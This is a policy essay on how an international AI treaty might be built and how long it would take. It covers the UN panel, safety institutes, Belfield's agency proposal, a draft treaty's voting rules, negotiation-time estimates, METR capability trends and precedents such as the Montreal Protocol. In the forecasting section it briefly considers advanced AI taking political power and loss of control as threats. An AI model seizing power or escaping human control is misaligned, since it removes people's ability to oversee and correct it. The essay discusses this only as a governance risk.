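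Secretary-General António Guterres wants much more from both bodies. He told the Security Council in November 2026 that countries should use them to agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The United States is an obstacle. Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* reports that Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation at the New Delhi summit in February, said "We totally reject global governance of AI".

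### The network of safety institutes

National AI safety institutes, unlike the UN panel, have direct access to some unreleased models. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. In Seoul the following year, ten countries and the EU agreed to form a network of such institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

The network's member institutes have since tested the same models together to see whether they get the same results. This helps prepare for a treaty, because a shared limit on dangerous abilities would mean little if American and Japanese testers measured them differently. But the network has no power over companies or countries. Each institute has only the authority its own government gives it, and much of the access to models is voluntary.

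The network and some of its members have also dropped "safety" from their names. In 2025, Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That December, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The technical work continues, but the new name fits a group of testing experts better than a future regulator. China was not a founding member of the network, and set up its own counterpart to the institutes in early 2025.

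### Belfield's four institutions

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes turning this network into an international agency, one of four institutions that would each develop in phases.

| Institution | Early steps | Eventual powers | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| National regulation | Companies report large training runs and assess their risks | Regulators approve training and release | Control over who can buy large numbers of chips |
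| International AI Agency | Safety institutes test models and share results | Monitoring of companies and inspections of data centres | National rules that it can harmonise |
| Secure Chips Agreement | A registry of advanced chips | Members refuse to sell chips to countries that break the agency's rules | The agency's judgment of who complies |
| Allied public-private partnership | A jointly funded pilot project | A single project absorbs other frontier AI projects in allied countries | Money, chips and expertise from allies and companies |

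The agency and the chips agreement depend on each other, as the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty do. If the agency found a country's practices unsafe, it could do little about them without the agreement. Exporters, in turn, would need the agency for an independent judgment on which countries to supply. Belfield avoids a deadlock by starting from existing export controls, which the United States and its allies can strengthen before either institution exists. A chip registry could start with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC.

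Withholding AI chips could be a strong penalty because chips go out of date quickly, so even a country with a stockpile would soon fall behind if it could not buy new ones. The chip supply chain is also more concentrated than the nuclear one. Every sensitive item that nuclear exporters control has at least six manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have three or fewer.

The partnership is less essential to the rest of the design. It would bring American companies and allied governments together to train frontier models in secure facilities, possibly under the agency's supervision. Belfield thinks this would be safer than leaving the work to companies or one government, but ranks it as the least feasible of the three.

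Belfield expects China to stay outside the agency, at least at first, because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to export controls and fears of espionage. Allies could then agree more easily, but the agency would have no access to the most important rival's data centres. The partnership might negotiate monitoring with adversaries only in its last phase, whereas the MIRI pathway includes China from the start.

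Belfield acknowledges that the whole design assumes more computing power will remain the main source of progress. Belfield expected the compute threshold for extra scrutiny to rise over time so that it covered only a few models. Efficiency gains since then are a reason to lower it, and they also mean that a country denied the newest chips could do more with the ones it has.

### One body or several

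In 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for superintelligence. The Carnegie Endowment thinks no single body could handle all of AI governance, and expects a "regime complex" of overlapping institutions, with none in charge of the others. Together, they would assess the science, set standards, share the benefits and protect international security.

Specialised bodies can work on these problems at the same time and have different members. Every country might join a scientific panel, while a few with advanced AI industries negotiate about security.

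The disadvantages of having several institutions are gaps, duplication and competition between them. A government that dislikes one body's rules can turn to another or found a rival. This may be tolerable for research or aid, since two programmes that train officials can both be useful. It is much more dangerous for a limit on training AI models, because a developer can avoid the limit by training in any country with looser rules.

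Scher and colleagues also expect a real agreement to be split into several separate agreements, much as governments created the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the American-Soviet arms treaties separately. But their draft gives a single body the final decision on every limit.

### A council with two vetoes

The draft would set up an Executive Council for political decisions and a Coalition Technical Body for daily work. The technical body would have divisions for tracking chips, checking how countries use them and controlling research. The council would appoint its director-general for four years, renewable once, and could dismiss them at any time. Council members would pay the whole regular budget.

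The United States and China could add members to the council only if both agreed, and they could invite other countries to join its discussions without giving them a vote. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can change the agreement quickly, and that neither power would join without a large say in it.

The draft compares the council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but none of that board's 35 members has a veto. In June 2025, the board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations although Russia and China voted against. The AI council would need consensus for any new decision, and its duties include approving inspections of suspected sites. Under the draft's voting rules, the United States or China could apparently block an inspection on its own territory.

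The draft partly makes up for this by letting the United States and China check on each other through their own intelligence services and inspectors. Smaller members would have much less protection. If the two countries privately agreed to ignore each other's violations, the other members could not outvote them.

Taiwan would need a special arrangement, because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China would not accept it as an ordinary member. The draft cites a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the IAEA inspects its nuclear facilities under an agreement that also involves the United States.

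### Whether weak bodies become strong

Belfield argues that an AI agency could grow gradually as the IAEA did, and that the first rules will create pressure to close loopholes and harmonise standards. The IAEA is the best evidence for this. By 2024 it had 178 member countries and far more intrusive inspections than at the start. But people cite the IAEA because it grew, so its history doesn't show how likely a new agency is to do the same. The Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada first conceived as an IPCC for AI, began in 2020 and became part of the OECD's AI work in 2024 without gaining any power over developers.

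The record of AI institutions since Belfield wrote is also mixed. The safety institutes tested new models, as the first phase of the agency required. But governments have not agreed on risk thresholds at the summits, which was among the next steps, and the American rules on reporting large training runs ended when Biden's executive order was revoked. Loopholes can create pressure to abandon a rule as well as to strengthen it.

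An early body is more likely to grow if it does work that a later treaty will need, so the safety institutes' joint tests are more promising than another forum for speeches. The UN panel could also help by giving countries a shared account of an accident. Neither the tests nor the panel can create the political will for binding limits, but both could shorten the work of setting those limits once governments are willing.

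The IAEA also had time to learn from its failures. Iraq's secret nuclear programme led to better inspections and never produced a bomb, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has remained useful even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons outside it. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built outside their agreement could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. If they are right, an AI agency that discovered its weaknesses through similar failures might not get a chance to correct them.

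An institution's rules can also favor its founders and be hard to change later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, still recognizes only the five nuclear powers that had tested a weapon by 1967. The IAEA's statute reserves board seats for members with the most advanced nuclear technology. In 1999, its members approved an amendment to enlarge the board, but by 2025 too few had ratified it for it to take effect.

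The MIRI council would be even harder to change, because either founder could keep new members out. If Belfield's agency began as a club of American allies, China would have had no part in writing its rules and might see a later invitation to join as a demand to accept American terms. Starting with every country, as the UN has done, avoids this problem but makes it harder to agree on strong powers.

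Founders can reduce the risk by requiring a review before an arrangement becomes permanent. The General Assembly can reconsider the mandates of the UN panel and the Dialogue in the session that opens in September 2027. In that review, supporters could ask for more access to information about frontier models, and the United States could argue for ending the panel.

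## How long agreements take and how fast AI is changing

Governments took forty years to give the IAEA its current inspection powers. Most AI roadmaps allow far less time, and past negotiations give some idea of whether that could be enough.

### Guest's estimate

In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated how long the United States and China would need to agree on limits for AI training. The agreement he considered would prohibit training runs likely to produce powerful AI with harmful goals, based on signs such as the size of the run. Members would check compliance through the chips themselves and on-site inspections, and would keep AI chips from countries outside the agreement. This is close to the fourth stage of the MIRI pathway, where the binding limits begin.

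Guest looked up how long past agreements had taken, sorted them into five classes and gave each class a weight:

| Class of past agreement | Weight | Mean years |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear arms agreements between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements to cover a major category of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 |
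| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 |

The weighted average is

0.1 × 3.4 + 0.2 × 3.9 + 0.2 × 9.4 + 0.2 × 2.9 + 0.3 × 3.2 = 4.54,

or about four and a half years. The safeguards agreements, in which members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept IAEA inspections, account for 1.88 of those years. Without them, the average of the other four classes is 2.66/0.8, or about 3.3 years.

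The safeguards agreements should arguably be left out, because Guest timed them from the day a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty until its agreement took effect, while the other classes are timed only until signing. But they are also the only class made up entirely of inspection agreements, and an AI treaty would need inspections. The five classes also provide less evidence than five separate samples would, because they overlap. For example, the first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is in more than one class.

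Guest's own estimate was four years, with a 90% chance that the true figure lay between two and eight. Guest went below the average mainly because of an expectation that frightened leaders would negotiate faster, but also thought AI could help find compromises. Agreement could take longer because AI is somewhat harder to inspect than many of the weapons in the sample, and because countries seem to have made fewer agreements since the Cold War ended.

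The four years begin at what Guest calls a "risk awareness moment", after which enough people fear extreme risks from AI to make drastic measures possible. Guest thought policymakers in at least one of the two countries would need to share this fear, and probably the public too. One country might be enough, because it could offer the other something in return for joining.

Even if such a moment came, with policymakers and the public in both countries alarmed and advocates pushing hard, Guest gave only about a 40% chance that the two governments would negotiate seriously. That figure is for the two-step format Guest considered most workable. The United States and its main allies first agree informally on what they want (60% likely), then open serious negotiations with China (70% likely), and 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The allies come first because China would not want a deal that left out countries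 such as Britain, which might build advanced AI themselves. An informal understanding among the allies is also quicker than a treaty and less likely to offend Beijing.

Guest was doubtful about agreements led by other countries because those countries would have no good way to compel the two powers to join. In eva b's plan, middle powers would use trade penalties to try to compel them.

### Whether the clock has started

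Political concern about AI has grown. During the main week of the 2026 UN General Assembly, 135 leaders raised worries about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, argues that the major powers are beginning to agree about the most catastrophic dangers.

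But Guest's test is whether drastic measures have become possible, and they do not yet look possible in Washington. In the same week of the General Assembly, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). The Accord he signed a few days later was voluntary. Leaders can voice worry about AI in a speech without committing to anything, so 135 speeches are weak evidence about what their governments would give up.

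Even if the moment came as early as December 2026, Guest's estimate would put the signing at the end of 2030, with a range from the end of 2028 to the end of 2034. If the moment comes later, those dates move back by the same amount.

### Signing and starting

Trade agreements provide a larger and more consistent set of dates. Hutt, in *With Brexit in mind, just how long do trade deals take*, cites a study by Caroline Freund and Christine McDaniel of the Peterson Institute, which found that 20 American trade deals took an average of 18 months to negotiate. A chart of the same data in Apollo's *It takes on average 18 months to sign a trade deal* (2025) shows an average of 45 months from the start of talks to implementation, including 27 months after signing.

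That is a problem for Guest's estimate, which only covers the time to signing. Guest gave a 70% chance that the AI agreement would be in force, or that countries would mostly be following it informally, within six months of signing. Frightened governments might well start complying at once, though some would want inspections in place first. The Chemical Weapons Convention was signed in January 1993 but did not enter into force until April 1997. The Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature in September 2024 and is still not in force.

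Long negotiations can also outlast the governments that began them. The American agreement with Panama took eight and a half years from the start of talks to implementation. President Bush opened the talks and President Obama completed the agreement, after a delay over Panama's labour practices and tax secrecy. An AI negotiation that started now and took four years would continue under a new American president from January 2029. However, Freund and McDaniel found that deals signed in an American presidential election year took about 40% less time, and they suggest this is because presidents want to complete what they started.

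The number of countries also affects how long an agreement takes. Berkeley economist Andrew Rose says in Transport Topics' *Trump May Need a Second Term to See Fruits* that agreements between two countries take less time. The global trade talks that began in Doha had lasted more than a decade, with no sign of ending soon, when Rose and Moser studied 88 regional agreements in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* This favours starting with the United States and China rather than the whole United Nations, at least for speed.

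These averages count only the agreements that governments completed. *Choosing not to conclude* (Konken 2021) traces every trade negotiation that the United States and Canada began between 1980 and 2020. They ratified 35 agreements and tried to negotiate another 31 without success. Nearly half of the attempts failed, even though the countries involved were mostly friendly, so the four-year average for completed agreements is a poor guide to the chances of having an AI treaty in four years.

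### What governments can do quickly

Some agreements take much less time. The United States and Jordan negotiated their trade deal in four months, and the final 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban took less than two weeks, though they followed years of failed negotiations.

An accident can greatly speed up an agreement. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by late September governments had adopted a convention that obliged them to warn each other of nuclear accidents. It entered into force a month later because it needed the consent of only three states. Governments did not adopt a convention on the safety of the power stations themselves until 1994. The shock quickly produced a duty to share information, which gradual AI roadmaps put first, but general safety rules took eight years.

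Pressure seems to speed up negotiations less when leaders don't share a fear. In April 2025 President Trump suspended new tariffs for 90 days and expected several trade deals by the end of that period. The administration found that negotiations take longer, according to CFR's *Trade Deals Need More Than Ninety Days*. The Scramble also allows governments about 90 days to turn its interim deal on AI into a durable agreement, although AI is a harder subject than trade and the leaders would be much more frightened.

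### How far AI could move in the meantime

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon on METR's tasks, which are largely about software, doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

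At one doubling every 3.6 months, four and a half years (54 months) allows 15 doublings, which would multiply the time horizon by 2¹⁵, or about 33,000. The table shows the same calculation for other lengths of negotiation, with a starting time horizon of 27 hours and 2,000 working hours in a year.

| Length of negotiation | Doublings | Time horizon at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (United States and Jordan) | 1.1 | 58 hours |
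| 18 months (average American trade deal) | 5 | 860 hours, or about five months of work |
| 2 years (low end of Guest's range) | 6.7 | 1.4 years of work |
| 3.3 years (average without safeguards agreements) | 11 | 28 years of work |
| 4.5 years (Guest's full average) | 15 | 440 years of work |

The lower rows are hard to interpret, because nobody can say what software task would take one person 440 years or how to test a model on it. But they do show that AI would change greatly during a negotiation of ordinary length. Even at half the current speed, task length would double seven or eight times in four and a half years of negotiation.

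The trend could slow down. METR's results are strongest on tasks whose answers a computer can check, which also suit reinforcement learning. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports much poorer results on work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research next depends on this sort of judgment, so a long time horizon in programming does not mean that AI can run a research programme. A shortage of chips or electricity could also slow progress, as could the deliberate pacing that negotiators would be discussing.

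AI progress could also speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It estimates that progress there was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise the evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. But much of the evidence METR found most informative had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic removed most of it, so outsiders have to take the estimate largely on trust.

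### What forecasters expect

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, within days of METR's assessment. They now all think that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, gave only a 50% chance that it would come before 2029. In their scenario *Plan A*, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, which would be too late if the new forecast is right.

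Others also expect very capable AI soon. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

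The researcher Ege Erdil is more sceptical. In a debate that Patel published in November 2026, he gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for the automation of all work. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and experienced forecasters in April and May 2026. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports their median date for AGI as 2050, the furthest of these forecasts. Under their demanding definition, AGI must outperform the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

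Part of this spread comes from the definitions, since Legg's "minimal" AGI would arrive before Erdil's full automation even if the two agreed about everything else. Recent progress supports the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had underestimated it. Experienced forecasters of world events were furthest off, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months took six to 18. This is a good reason to distrust the panel's caution about the next year or two, but it doesn't show whether the last steps to full automation will take three years or twenty.

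On Guest's estimate, an agreement would be signed at the end of 2030. That is three years after the date Lifland and colleagues expect, about when Patel expects, and a decade before Erdil's median forecast. Whether an agreement comes before or after the forecast date therefore depends more on the forecaster than on whether negotiations take 3.3 or 4.5 years.

Limits on training may also stop working before any of these dates, in which case an agreement would come too late. Another forecaster, who built on Guest's figures in 2023, considered three ways this could happen: AI might stop needing large numbers of chips, take political power soon after becoming very capable, or become so embedded in the economy that nobody could restrict it. This forecaster gave at least a 40% chance that there would be enough time, and thought inspectors would need six to 12 months after signing to make oversight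 work. The sixfold yearly efficiency gains that Ho and colleagues found make the first possibility more serious than it looked in 2023.

### Two deadlines

In *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society (2025) asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI to prohibit everywhere, and to have the prohibitions in operation, with strong enforcement, by then. More than 300 prominent people have signed the call, including 11 former heads of state and ministers.

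That left governments about 15 months, less than the shortest time in Guest's range. The campaign's own list of next steps was more modest. Governments would endorse the first red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 and settle a fuller set at the UN Dialogue in July. By the end of the year, they would only begin negotiating a treaty, after either a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by willing countries. The New Delhi declaration was mostly about access to AI, and the Dialogue produced only a summary by its co-chairs. With less than four weeks left, the deadline looks certain to pass without a treaty.

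The Global Call cites the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as evidence that rivals can agree on prohibitions. They are good evidence of that, but they don't show that rivals can agree within 15 months. The campaign has had more success with preparation. In six workshops across five countries, participants kept naming the same six dangers, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Agreement on a list of dangers would save negotiators some time, but they would still have to decide exactly what to forbid and how to check compliance.

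At the summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, António Guterres set a later deadline. He asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", according to a report by the news agency AFP in The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). In the UN's own account, published by allAfrica as *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he asked them only to "begin discussions". The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models, with help for countries that need it. Guterres described it as "principles-based", and a set of principles is much easier to finish in a year than a limit on training. AFP still calls international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete.

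Guterres had also wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons in 2026. But two days before the Barbados summit, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). One critic counted 14 years of talks up to that point. Most countries supported work towards a treaty, but the conference decides by consensus, so a single country can stop it. "Diplomats are very slow", said Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and his successor will have to decide whether to keep the date he set.

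### Acting before a treaty is ready

People who think there is too little time disagree about what to do. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on risks from AI, would skip the early stages. He wants every country to immediately require licences for advanced AI, hold companies and their executives liable for serious harm, ban recursive self-improvement and bar companies that do not comply from its market. Countries could do this without waiting for a treaty, but those that build frontier models would have to be among them, unless the others had markets too valuable for AI companies to lose.

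The Scramble and *Plan A* instead rely on interim deals. Guest also thought the agreement might begin as an informal arrangement, followed later by a treaty, or perhaps not. Amodei's compulsory waits between models would give negotiators more time by slowing AI down. If development ran at half speed, a two-year negotiation would span as many doublings as a one-year negotiation does now.

Guest mostly recommended preparation. Systems for monitoring computing power seemed the most valuable thing to build, because every version of the agreement would need them. Guest advised against campaigning for the agreement itself except when a rare opportunity arose, such as world leaders showing serious interest. The speeches and declarations of autumn 2026 arguably amount to such an opportunity. Advocates could also try to hasten the risk awareness moment, though Guest warned that raising the alarm might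 convince reckless people that AI was worth racing for.

One objection to hurrying is that it produces weak agreements. Freund says of trade deals, in Transport Topics, that "Probably 20% of the agreement takes up 80% of the time". Negotiators with a deadline are likely to leave out that 20%, which in an AI treaty would probably include inspections and the question of who gets to stay ahead. A treaty without those parts might take the place of a stronger one, as critics of gradual plans fear, unless the parties set a date to negotiate the rest.

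Hurried drafters may also choose the wrong rules. Guest expected that even very worried governments might negotiate more slowly than they could, because they would still be learning which measures reduce the danger. Going slowly is sensible if the science is improving quickly, but the rules also go out of date during the talks. With efficiency improving sixfold a year, a compute threshold chosen at the start of talks would have to be about 3,000 times lower four and a half years later, when the parties signed, to cover equally capable models.

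Drafters can avoid part of this problem by settling slow matters, such as inspection rights and voting rules, early and choosing the threshold last. The conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues similarly combines measures governments could apply immediately with a structure they can adapt as research continues. A mistaken threshold then does less damage, provided the parties can still agree to change it.

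## Earlier staged regimes that reached binding limits

Some older regimes moved from a soft first step to a binding limit in less than the four years Guest allows for an AI agreement, while others took decades. All five in the table reached at least a binding rule or a fixed date for one, so they are weak evidence of how often staged plans succeed.

| Regime | First soft step | First binding limit | Years between | Did the main producers join? | What unlocked the move | Later tightening |
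|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Vienna Convention, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 2.5 | Yes, though China and India waited for funding | The ozone hole and the prospect of substitutes | Repeated, from a partial cut to a complete ban |
| European air pollution | Geneva convention, 1979 | Sulphur protocol, 1985 | 6 | Partly; Britain, Poland and the United States stayed out | Damage to German forests, then a pledge by ten countries | New protocols in 1994 and 1999, amended in 2012 |
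| Chemical weapons | Ban on use, 1925; promise of talks, 1972 | Ban on possession, 1993 | 68 from the ban on use, 21 from the promise | Yes, including the United States and Russia | Soviet acceptance of inspections and the end of the Cold War | More nerve agents listed in 2019 |
| Nuclear tests | Moratorium, 1958 | Partial ban, 1963 | 5 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did; France and China did not | Leaving out underground tests | Size limit signed in 1974; the full ban of 1996 is not in force |
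| Aviation emissions | Scheme adopted in 2016, with voluntary phases from 2021 | Mandatory phase, 2027 | 11 | The United States takes part without a national law; China rejects the deadline | A European plan to charge foreign airlines | Baseline changed in 2022, though whether this was stricter is debatable |

### Ozone

The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its parties to cooperate on research into the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light, but did not restrict any chemicals. Chemists had warned since 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. Two months after governments adopted the convention, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their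 production and use of CFCs by 1999.

Scientists did not firmly establish that CFCs caused the ozone hole until after the Montreal Protocol was signed, so the negotiators had to write rules that could change with the evidence. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* describes the expert panels they set up to assess the science and the available technology. They also created a procedure for strengthening the controls. Parties can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical through an "adjustment", which automatically applies to every country that has ratified the protocol, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. If consensus fails, two thirds of the parties can adopt an adjustment by vote, though they have always reached consensus. Adding a new chemical is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the states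 that ratify it. The UN Environment Programme lists five amendments between 1990 and 2016.

The parties used these powers quickly. In 1990 they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000. In 1992, just over five years after Montreal, they brought the date forward to 1996 for industrial countries, three years before the original deadline for the 50% cut. Megumi Seki of the UN's Ozone Secretariat told Mongabay (2021) that this was "a step-by-step, not a cold-turkey approach", in which regular assessments gave the parties grounds for each decision.

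Substitutes made the later steps affordable. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had mostly stopped looking for them because CFCs were cheaper, but in 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market. CFCs were also a small part of its business, and American producers already faced rules at home, so a global limit would at least put their foreign competitors under the same restrictions. The modest first limit changed what companies invested in, which made a stricter limit cheaper, and this is the strongest support for the gradual approach among the cases here.

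Trade rules and financial aid brought in the remaining countries. The protocol restricted trade in CFCs with non-members so that producers could not just move abroad, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Developing countries got extra time to comply and help with the cost. According to the timeline in the Multilateral Fund's *The challenge*, a promise of aid in 1989 led to a funding mechanism in 1990 and a working fund on 1 January 1991. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

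Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Countries therefore amended the protocol in 2016 to phase down HFCs too, which could avoid about half a degree of warming by 2100, according to C2ES's *The Montreal Protocol*. The EPA expects the ozone layer to heal fully near the middle of the century.

AI shares some features with the ozone case. A coalition could deny advanced chips to countries that don't join, and the UN's scientific panel could do some of the work of the ozone panels. Automatic adjustments would suit a falling compute threshold better than the vetoes in the MIRI draft.

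DuPont could replace one coolant with another, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable substitute for frontier models. The safe-by-design systems that ControlAI hopes for in its last phase might become one, but nobody knows how to build them. Extra CFCs also gave no country a military advantage. Violations of the ozone treaty can be detected in the air, whereas an illegal training run produces no gas that a foreign research station could measure. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China, after which the emissions fell.

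### Sulphur and acid rain in Europe

European governments took longer to limit the sulphur pollution that drifted across borders and fell as acid rain. The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, which they adopted with the United States and Canada in Geneva in 1979, set no targets for cutting emissions. It did support a shared monitoring programme that estimated how much of each country's pollution ended up in the others. These estimates made it harder for a government to deny that its power stations were damaging a neighbour's lakes.

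The measurements alone did not produce a limit. West Germany resisted one until about 1982, when reports of dying forests at home changed its position. In March 1984, ten countries voluntarily pledged to cut their sulphur emissions by 30%. In 1985, within 16 months of the pledge, 21 countries made that cut binding in a protocol signed in Helsinki. Each had to bring its emissions 30% below 1980 levels by 1993.

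Some of the most important polluters stayed out, including Britain, Poland and the United States. The Soviet Union joined partly because the text let a country cut either its total emissions or the amount that crossed its borders. Since the wind mostly blows from the west, the second option required less of the Soviet Union than of most other members.

Researchers disagree about how much the protocol achieved. According to InforMEA, a UN-backed portal on environmental treaties, the 21 parties together cut their emissions by more than half by 1993, all of them met the target, and eleven achieved cuts of at least 60%. Several early statistical studies concluded that members had reduced emissions further than they would have without the protocol. But when Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, accounted for the fact that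 countries had chosen whether to join, they found no significant effect. Isaksen (2018) cites two later studies that also found no significant effect, along with evidence that the 1988 protocol on nitrogen oxides had a small one.

Individual countries' records support the sceptics. French emissions had already fallen by more than 30% when France signed, largely because nuclear power was replacing coal and oil. Britain refused to sign and still cut its emissions by roughly a third by 1993. The target probably did not force much change, since some members had met it in advance and a leading non-member also met it. This is the selection problem from the debate over treaty statistics, and it could not have been detected from members' perfect compliance.

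The protocol may still have helped by keeping governments and scientists at work on a better one. *Twenty-five years of SO2 emission reduction in Europe* (Vestreng et al., 2007) contrasts the protocol's uniform percentage cut with the 1994 and 1999 protocols, which set different ceilings for different countries. The negotiators in 1994 started from how much acid the soil and water in each area could absorb, then used the shared models to work out which countries' cuts would help most. They could hardly have done this in 1979. Britain, which had not joined the earlier protocol, joined the 1994 one.

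Sulphur dioxide emissions in Europe have fallen by 80% since the 1990s and nitrogen emissions by 50%, according to the Finnish environment institute Syke. The treaties are only one possible cause, because EU law also restricted power stations, gas replaced coal, and much of Eastern Europe's heavy industry closed after communism fell.

Joint testing by national safety institutes is the closest AI equivalent to the monitoring programme, and it could likewise make a later limit more precise, even if an early limit changes little. But sulphur regulators had nine years between their crude protocol and their better one, and no single power station could do irreversible harm in that time. Partial membership also helped, because each tonne of sulphur that a willing country avoided emitting reduced the pollution reaching its neighbours' forests.

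### Chemical weapons

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. It was legally binding from the start, but its requirements were limited. States could still develop and stockpile the weapons, nobody had the right to carry out inspections, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Italy used poison gas in Ethiopia a decade later, although both countries had joined, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s.

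In 1972, governments banned biological weapons completely, without inspections, but postponed the harder question of chemical weapons. In the same treaty, they promised to continue negotiating on chemical weapons, which kept the subject on the agenda but set no deadline. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not open for signature until January 1993.

Disagreement over inspections caused much of the delay in negotiating a chemical weapons ban. In 1984 the United States proposed letting inspectors demand access to suspected sites at short notice, which few people expected Moscow to accept. Mikhail Gorbachev's government accepted the principle in 1987. Two years later the two countries agreed to exchange data on their stockpiles and visit each other's sites, and in 1990 they agreed to stop production and destroy most of their chemical weapons. In 1991, after the Gulf War, in which American troops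 had feared an Iraqi gas attack, the United States dropped its demands to keep a small stockpile and a right to retaliate in kind.

This looks a lot like the MIRI pathway, with an exchange of confidential information between two rivals, practical tests and then a full treaty with inspectors. Governments also held trial inspections at their own chemical plants before the text was final, and the chemical industry helped design the rules. But the sequence worked only after Soviet policy had changed for other reasons. The two governments had talked for most of the preceding 15 years without getting near an agreement.

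The final design of the Chemical Weapons Convention helped it spread. Any 65 ratifications were enough to bring it into force, so no single country could block it. Members also had to restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-members. American chemical companies stood to lose foreign sales if the United States stayed out, and the US Senate consented to ratification a few days before the treaty took effect in April 1997. The treaty now has 193 members, and in 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that members had declared.

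Undeclared weapons have been a bigger problem for the Chemical Weapons Convention than declared ones. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over a declared stockpile, but international investigators later found that it had continued to use chemical weapons. Members have extended the controls, adding the Novichok family of nerve agents in 2019 after an attack with one in the English city of Salisbury. But they have been reluctant to use their strongest tool, short-notice inspections, which were hard to negotiate. No member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years.

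Chemicals and AI both have far more civilian than military uses, so inspectors for either have to enter commercial sites without exposing trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers during an inspection. This would not work in an AI data centre, where inspectors would need to know what the computers were doing.

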